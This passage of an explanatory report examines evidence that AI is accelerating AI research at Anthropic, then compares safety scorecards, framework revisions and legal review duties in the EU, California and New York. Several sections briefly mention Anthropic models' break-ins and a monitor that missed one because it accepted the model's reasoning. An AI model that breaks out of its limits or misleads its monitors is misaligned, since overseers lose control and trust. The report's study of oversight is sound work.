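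The main public evidence is Anthropic's benchmark index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts only for errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Across that range, the past year would have brought between 13 months and nearly three years of progress at the earlier pace.

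The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration was smaller than it looks.

The choice of baseline matters for a similar reason. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, but its policy requires a comparison with the fastest rate it had sustained. If that rate was 20 percent higher than the average METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

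Unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that, from public models alone, someone could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The newer internal models are hard to reconcile with that view. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so its data also included models that the public never received.

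By November there had been several estimates of the acceleration:

| Published in 2026 | Estimated acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1.86 or 4.28 times | Anthropic's index, with two starting points for the new trend |
| August | Below 2 times; 1.97 by METR's calculation | Leading indicators in the risk report |
| Late September | At least 1.5 times | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
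| November | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 to 3 | METR's judgment of all the evidence |

These estimates use different measures, so they can't show whether the acceleration was growing. All of them exceed the 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI's help.

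METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a figure.

The 80 percent figure affects whether Anthropic had met its threshold. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The policy also requires the pace to be double the expected rate without AI, which would be 2.4 times the old pace.

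Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compares the new pace only with the fastest pace before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reading and the stricter one differ by less than METR's margin of error, so the public numbers can't show which is right.

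### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

1. **From overall progress to better methods.** Compute and better methods both contribute to progress. In the policy's example, each multiplies effective compute by 3 in a normal year. To reach 81 while compute still contributes only 3, better methods have to contribute 27, which is three normal years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra estimates that methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She then uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

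2. **From better methods to labor.** Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, using a standard formula from economics called a Cobb-Douglas function:

   Rate of improvement = labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate takes 4 times as much labor, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

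3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Researchers find the easiest improvements first. After several months at the faster pace, each new improvement takes more work, so AI has to provide more help just to keep the pace up. Cotra therefore estimates that the speedup of labor is now about 10-fold.

Cotra means that it is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

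The answer depends heavily on the equal weights in the second step. The table below uses the same formula with other weights:

| Weight on labor | Labor needed to double the rate of improvement | Labor needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

The answer also depends on METR's estimate. With equal weights, and with compute and methods contributing equally to normal progress, an overall acceleration of 1.3 times requires 2.6 times the labor, while an acceleration of 3 times requires 25 times the labor.

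In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, a figure similar to Cotra's. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The developers in its 2025 trial had believed that AI made them faster when it had slowed them down, so the match between the polls and Cotra's calculation only weakly supports either.

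Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimated the speedup from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded in July that, if each line of code was as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with these assumptions. By Cotra's formula, doubling labor speeds up progress in methods by about 1.4 times and overall progress by about 1.2 times. Kwa's result is a lower limit, so it is compatible with METR's estimate but doesn't require the pace of progress to have doubled.

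Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For it to compound, each new generation of models would have to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

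Benchmark trends describe models after the research that produced them is done. OpenAI and Anthropic have also measured how much of the research their models do, which should change before benchmark trends do.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

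These figures don't show that OpenAI is ahead. Agents could complete half of their tasks while people still led all of the research, if people chose every task and decided what to do with the results. A model could also lead a project and still need frequent correction.

Each measure can also change for reasons other than ability. OpenAI's staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Staff may also learn which tasks not to give agents, which would raise it. Anthropic's figure rests on ratings by its own models, which may overlook the same problems as the model they rate. One of the company's monitors had already missed a break-in because it accepted a model's reasoning.

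Both companies found that their models' ability varied greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes Claude as matching or outperforming skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still having large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

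That gap is hard to reconcile with a 10-fold speedup. If choosing goals takes 30 percent of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with it, the researcher can become at most 3.3 times faster, even if everything else takes no time. To become 10 times faster, the researcher needs AI's help with at least 90 percent of the work. Claude's judgment may have improved since June, or easy-to-run experiments may have reduced the need for good judgment. If neither is true, Cotra's estimate is probably too high.

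Extrapolating from the company's measures is risky because the result depends on the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. For example, if Claude's share was 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, a straight line through the two points reaches 51 percent in February 2027. If the odds instead keep multiplying at the same rate, as they do in the middle of an S-shaped curve, the share reaches 92 percent by then.

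### The filings of October and November

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing the United States requires before a company sells shares to the public, is dated October 26. Anthropic amended it on November 2 and November 10. Zinner quotes all three versions of the filing's warning about accelerating research.

In October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterward. On November 2 it disclosed that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after the fact. The company now said it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes the new text on AI safety in the November 2 version.

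Eight days later, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. It said the determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not relied on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic kept the admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration, but removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

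The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since the system card was about one model and the filing was about the company's future progress. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the alarm in the filing. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

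A securities filing is an unusual place for a safety alarm, and Anthropic had reasons both to understate and to overstate the acceleration. A company has a reason to disclose a serious risk early, because investors may sue if its prospectus leaves the risk out. But investors may pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. A week after the alarm, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 to $64 billion in total. None of this shows that the determination was wrong, but it is a reason to want to see the evidence.

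### Expecting a doubling or waiting to see one

Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". METR dates the change in the index to October 2025, and the first sharp rise was visible about six months later, in April 2026. Anthropic publicly reported a less than twofold acceleration in August, ten months after the change, and METR published its estimate of about twofold in November, after 13 months. At twice the old pace, those 13 months brought as much progress as about 26 months would have before. AI may not have been the main cause at first, so the lag in detecting AI's contribution could be shorter.

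A trigger based on expectations can come before most of this lag. If Anthropic's internal forecasts show that the next models will double the pace, the company can start strengthening security while those models are still in training.

But outsiders can't check such a trigger in the same way. METR was able to recalculate the August figure because the private report contained measurements. The November determination depends on forecasts, and the filing does not specify which future models it covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, so there is no date on which anyone could say that the alarm was false. A company that didn't want to sound an alarm could also forecast less progress, and its forecast would be just as hard to dispute.

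Forecasts of acceleration have been unreliable even from careful observers, as Greenblatt's estimate for 2026 shows. An expectation-based trigger will therefore produce more false alarms and more misses of its own. Whether these errors are acceptable depends on what the company does in response to the trigger. Improving logs and security a year too early takes some money and staff time, but doing so a year too late could leave the company's most dangerous models open to theft. It makes sense to take measures like these based on an expectation. A long halt to training would cost far more, and investors and competitors would demand measurements to justify it.

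A developer can use both triggers. An expected doubling would start the preparations, and an observed one would require the full safeguards whether or not the developer had predicted it. The developer could also give a dated copy of its forecast to an outside evaluator, who could later publish how accurate it was without revealing anything useful to competitors.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and might help competitors speed up their own work. METR could state that Anthropic had redacted something and say whether a conclusion depended on it.

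| Conclusion | What the public can examine | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has roughly doubled | The benchmark index and METR's alternative analyses | Much of the other evidence of acceleration |
| AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration | Interviews and informal staff polls | METR's main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration | METR's conclusion | The analysis of particular bottlenecks |
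| Anthropic has met its threshold, on expectation | The wording of the filing | Forecasts for future models |

Readers can meaningfully judge only the first of these conclusions, and the public evidence for it is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling. For the rest, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even readers with full access might not agree, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

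Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could spread the acceleration the threshold is meant to warn about. It applies less clearly to a forecast of benchmark scores, which would show competitors how fast Anthropic expects to improve but would not reveal its methods.

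Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. Lawmakers could then see the forecasts and the analysis of bottlenecks, which they would need to estimate how much warning time will be left in 2027.

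## Repeated audits and scorecards: whether practice is improving

Outsiders can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but they can read the policies and test reports that AI companies publish. Several groups score this material every year or so. Their results don't show steady improvement. More companies have safety policies than in 2024, and grades on one widely reported scorecard rose through 2025. But in 2026, half of the previously graded companies received lower grades on it, and four leading developers weakened or dropped promises to pause.

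### What would count as improvement

Better risk mapping should show up in at least five ways:

- The map covers more risks, including some that nobody had named when the company first drew it.
- The thresholds are clearer, so that two people who see the same test results agree on whether a model has crossed one.
- The estimates have better support, such as a trial with people in place of an expert's guess.
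- The company corrects mistakes faster. Anthropic took seven months to find the earliest of its models' break-ins, so finding the next one within a week would be progress.
- Fewer serious events come as a surprise. Counting surprises fairly requires a dated list of what the company expected, because people tend to remember having seen things coming.

A company can improve its documents without changing its conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the report that would normally contain them.

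Conduct can also improve while the world becomes less safe. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 80 percent of 100 attempted attacks one year and 90 percent of 300 the next. The share of attacks that succeed halves, but the number rises from 20 to 30.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

The most detailed reading of the documents comes from SaferAI, the nonprofit whose method for setting triggers was described earlier. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' policies, as they stood in 2025, against 65 criteria taken from that method. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered more.

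A policy gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10 percent for a bare acknowledgment, 50 percent for a moderately developed answer and 100 percent for an exemplary one. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
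| Analyzing and evaluating them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 percent. The last column gives the score of an imaginary policy that combines the best answer from any company on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so many companies could improve their policies by copying from others. The gap between the combined policy and the median is widest in governance, where AI companies can imitate the risk officers and auditors that banks and airlines have long had. In risk analysis, even the combined policy scores only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods yet.

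The most common gaps are in the basic steps of risk mapping. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 percent for committing to look for risks outside their existing categories, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median score was 6 percent for safeguards against losing control of a model and 0 percent for having an executive risk officer.

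These figures measure a young industry against what SaferAI would expect of aviation or nuclear power, so a score of 18 percent doesn't mean that a company has taken 18 percent of the precautions it needs.

### One criterion at work

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company monitors changes in risk that come from outside its model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to get dangerous help from a model. In the earlier theft example, such a change nearly doubled the risk from an unchanged model.

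Ten of the twelve companies got 0 or 10 percent because they tracked only what their models could do. Meta got 25 percent for acknowledging that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50 percent, because it says in its framework that it uses "model independent information" to assess risk.

That 50 percent score depends on judgment. A stricter scorer might have given 25 percent, because the framework's example of such information is the company's own progress in speeding up AI research, which reveals little about attackers. The score is also based on a policy statement, so Google DeepMind would get the same 50 percent whether it had a large team monitoring criminal forums or no one doing so.

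Readers can at least check the reasoning, because SaferAI published a quotation and an explanation for each of its 780 scores. It also disclosed that it had helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

Companies can rank differently when a scorecard grades only their frameworks. SaferAI, which grades only frameworks, gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and test reports, gives Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

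### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its researchers collect public evidence and survey the companies. A panel of seven experts grades each company in up to six domains, including testing, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. A company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades.

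The Future of Life Institute has published four editions since November 2024. The table shows the first and the two most recent, with the latest numerical scores in parentheses. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
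| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

The top four companies all had higher grades in December 2025 than in 2024. Among the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one company's grade then rose, three stayed the same and four fell.

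Some of these changes are too small to mean much. A C+ requires a score of 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If four experts graded OpenAI in each of six domains, raising one expert's grade in one domain from C to C+ would have added 0.3 ÷ 24, or about 0.013, to the overall score. Two such increases would have kept OpenAI at C+.

An industry average depends on which companies are included. The nine scores for July 2026 average 1.27, or 1.39 without Mistral. Adding Mistral, a newcomer, therefore lowered the average by 0.12 points, on top of the fall from lower grades.

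The criteria were more stable. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both new indicators are in the domain on current harms, so a company's grade there could fall even if its behavior didn't change. The panel also had one new member, and the experts may weight the indicators as they like. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much any of this affected the results.

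A company's grade can also fall because it discloses less. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it leaves out protections against model theft because companies rarely describe them.

Grades for companies' plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities were among the lowest, but they rose slightly. In December 2025 no company scored above a D, The Independent reported. In the July 2026 scorecard, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+.

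The July edition used evidence available by June 3. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on July 30, so the panel could not have known about them when it gave Anthropic, the top-ranked company, a C+.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has run longer, but its criteria have changed more. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as whether they have published their risk thresholds, with one point for each satisfactory answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of all three editions.

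| Edition | Companies | Average score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same questions, but companies sent in their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 55 new questions, 36 altered and 9 unchanged; first Chinese companies |

Part of the 21-point rise in 2024 reflected real gains in disclosure, since the new reports contained information that companies had never made public, on about 17 questions per company on average. But a company that had simply published little before could now gain points by filling in a form, so the rise doesn't measure how much companies would have disclosed without being asked.

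Wan and colleagues conclude that this progress has deteriorated. Adding new companies can't explain the whole fall, because six companies they had also scored in 2024 lost an average of 15.5 points. Amazon lost 2 and Mistral lost 37. But harder questions could explain much of it. A company used to get a point for saying that its model could do things like "text generation", and now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

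Two other facts are better evidence of decline because they don't depend on the new questions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that sent reports when the researchers approached them also fell, from 14 of 19 in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025.

The scoring is fairly consistent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89 percent of them. If each had given points to a random 40 percent of the answers, they would have agreed on only 52 percent.

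But the index measures disclosure, so a company could get full marks on risk assessment by publishing a poor assessment in full. IBM's score of 95, the highest ever, is evidence that outsiders can examine its work, but not that its models are safer than those of Anthropic, which scored about half that or less.

### How an average can rise when nothing has improved

Changing the criteria can also make practice appear to improve when it hasn't. In this invented scorecard, the publisher replaces one hard criterion with an easy one, and the companies don't change their practices.

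| Criterion | Average score, year 1 | Average score, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of risks | 40 | 40 |
| Clear thresholds | 30 | 30 |
| Speed of correction | 20 | 20 |
| Support for estimates | 10 | dropped |
| Has published a policy | not yet included | 90 |
| Average of all criteria used | 25 | 45 |
| Average of the three kept criteria | 30 | 30 |

The headline average rises by 20 points, but the average of the three criteria used in both years stays at 30. The new criterion could even hide a decline. If the score for clear thresholds had fallen from 30 to 15, the average of those three criteria would have dropped to 25, but the headline average would still have risen from 25 to about 41.

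### METR's count of policy elements

METR counts how many policies contain each of nine elements, rather than grading them. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all with capability thresholds. The December 2025 version covered twelve, nine of them with thresholds. The share fell from 100 to 75 percent because the longer list added three companies whose policies lack thresholds, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

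Counting the policies that contain an element doesn't measure how strong that element is. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies. SaferAI, reading policies from the same companies, gave them a median score of 20 percent for governance, and seven scored zero for internal audit. METR found conditions for halting development in eight policies, but SaferAI gave no company more than 50 percent for a commitment to halt when its safeguards fall short.

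### Revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind

Comparing two versions of one company's policy avoids the problem of a changing list of companies. SaferAI did this for xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks in 2025.

xAI's February draft used "would" for many commitments, and its August version used "may". The company also dropped a commitment to have outside experts attack its safeguards. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the August version no longer included them.

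Google DeepMind's revised framework improved in some ways and got worse in others. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending it to manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, but SaferAI found that some thresholds had become vaguer. The old version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The old version also named three internal councils that might review decisions, while the new one mentions an "appropriate governance function".

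Vaguer wording may be an honest correction if the old number was arbitrary. But SaferAI complains that neither company explained the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had learned something or were backing out of a promise.

### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic did explain its most disputed revision. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the company's public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

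Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that it was high either. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards, since a RAND report called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes an Anthropic executive, who said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

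*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that the company also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could require a costly pause.

The new version improved some parts of the policy and weakened others:

| Aspect | Improved | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Adds sabotage by AI models and reports on some internal models | Drops radiological and nuclear weapons |
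| Thresholds | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the industry | Sets safeguards only for the next level of capability |
| Support for estimates | Requires a risk report every three to six months, with the company's reasoning | Requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances |
| Correction | Sets public safety goals and promises updates on them | Makes the goals nonbinding and lets Anthropic grade itself |

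METR's successive reviews of the risk reports suggest that the new requirement has some value, because METR could criticize reasoning that Anthropic did not previously have to publish.

Critics were mainly concerned that Anthropic had dropped its promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have drawn intense scrutiny, but that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report probably won't.

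Yet the two became more favorable after studying the new policy. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and that a footnote to the old promise let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

The dispute depends mainly on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. If it would not have, the new policy is more accurate and the public lost little protection, although the policy would score lower on a scorecard that gives credit for firm promises. If it would have, the revision removed one of the few constraints on the industry. Nobody can settle the question now. OpenAI's halt of internal work on Astra in August 2026 is evidence that a company will sometimes stop work in response to an alarm, though the halt was brief and covered only some of that work.

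Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adopting the new reports. By June 2026, the institute's reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pause commitments too. The timing doesn't show that they were following Anthropic, because all four faced the same competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the pattern as voluntary safeguards weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

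Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May. Its policy page lists a redline (a copy with every change marked) for each of those versions, but not for version 3.0, where readers most needed one.

### What a sound series needs

None of the three scored series yet gives a reliable measure of change over time:

| Series | Criteria kept | Scoring | Evidence published | Checks on conduct |
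|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Fixed method, but the 2024 edition also scored other documents | One scorer for each part, then two reviewers | Quotation and reason for each score | None |
| AI Safety Index | 35 of 37 in 2026 | Panel of seven | Evidence, but not individual grades | Some, mostly from public sources |
| Transparency Index | 9 of 100 in 2025 | Two scorers for each answer | Companies' reports and scores | Disclosure only |

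A publisher should keep the wording of a core set of criteria the same in each edition and separately report the average score on them for companies that appear in both editions. When it has to replace many criteria at once, it can score companies on both the old and new sets for one edition. If the Stanford researchers had also scored the 2025 companies on the old questions, readers could see how much of the 17-point fall came from the new questions being harder.

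Several people should score each company before they discuss it, and the publisher should release their separate scores. A half-grade drop is stronger evidence that a company's practice has worsened if all seven experts on a panel lowered their marks than if a strict new member joined. Scorers should not help write the policies they judge.

Checks on conduct are the hardest to arrange, but some require only publication dates. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and kept that promise with its first two, published just under six months apart in February and August 2026. Checking other promises, such as a commitment to test every new model with its refusals removed, requires access to the company. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review, but in the version SaferAI read, that review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

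An auditor with access to a company could pick ten of its promises at random and ask for proof of each. A company that keeps 60 percent of its promises would pass all ten checks less than 1 percent of the time, while one that keeps 90 percent would pass about 35 percent of the time. A clean result would therefore rule out widespread neglect but not an occasional lapse. For this reason, the auditor should always check the few promises whose failure could be catastrophic, such as security against theft, and sample only from the rest.

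## What laws, standards and company policies require by way of review

Until 2025, AI companies mostly decided when to review their safety policies and whether to allow outside audits. The European Union and California now require some reviews, New York will do so from January 1, 2027, and six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Most of these rules require companies to keep their documents up to date, but few require them to test whether their risk assessment methods work.

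### Three duties of review

A rule that requires "review" may mean any of three jobs:

- Reassessing a model: have its risks changed, for example because users have connected it to new tools?
- Revising the framework: are the company's thresholds, safeguards and responsibilities still right, and do staff follow them?
- Testing the method: would the company's tests and monitors reveal a danger if there were one?

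Anthropic did all three after its models' break-ins, but only the third, running its monitors on the transcripts, showed that one monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Without that step, Anthropic would have updated its documents but left this gap in its monitoring.

Specialists sometimes confuse these duties. The law firm BCLP writes in its summary of the EU's code of practice that companies must carry out the risk assessment at least every 12 months. The code sets that deadline for reviewing the framework. It normally requires a company to update the reports on its most capable models every six months, so a company that relied on the summary could update them six months late.

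### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the company reviews | How often | What forces an early review | Who checks | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Framework and a report on each model | Framework yearly; reports on the most capable models every six months | Serious incidents, near misses, weaker safeguards, changed abilities | EU AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to control the risk |
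| California's SB 53 | Framework; risks from models used internally | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries every three months by default | Events the company names in its framework | Attorney General; emergency services office receives reports | Framework, reasons for changes, a report with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Framework | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Much as in California | New state office and Attorney General | Much as in California |
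| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risk map, measurements and process | The organization decides | The organization decides | Nobody officially | Nothing required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessments and management system | "Planned intervals" | Significant changes | Internal auditors; a certifier if the company wants a certificate | Usually just the certificate |
| White House Accord | Controls on frontier models | Not specified | Not specified | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | A roadmap for the controls |

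### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission says they can comply by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the requirement, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

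A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company reviewing its framework to check whether the framework is adequate for the risks, then whether the company has followed it and why any lapses occurred. Every revision needs a changelog with reasons, and the company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as when training compute reaches a given amount or users get a new stage of access.

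The code also comes closest to legally requiring companies to test the method. Evaluations must be rigorous enough for their results to hold outside the test. A company must update its report on a model if something undermines that validity or if testing methods improve a great deal. But the company judges whether this has happened, and it doesn't have to compare its past predictions with later events. It must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

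### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. It must also publish any "material modification" within 30 days, with a justification. This rule partly addresses SaferAI's complaint that xAI and Google DeepMind did not explain their 2025 revisions. However, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". A company might regard a change from "would" to "may" as mere editing.

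With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which matters for dangers that arise before release.

No provision requires the developer to show that its tests work or to hire an auditor. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise in the framework to test its methods would be enforceable. That also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the developer to promise less.

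New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought the act close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists the remaining provisions). However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act. The department might be able to add some checks on methods without new legislation.

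### Incident reports

Incident reports are the most common event-driven duty, and the deadlines differ widely:

| Regime | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
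| New York | 72 hours |

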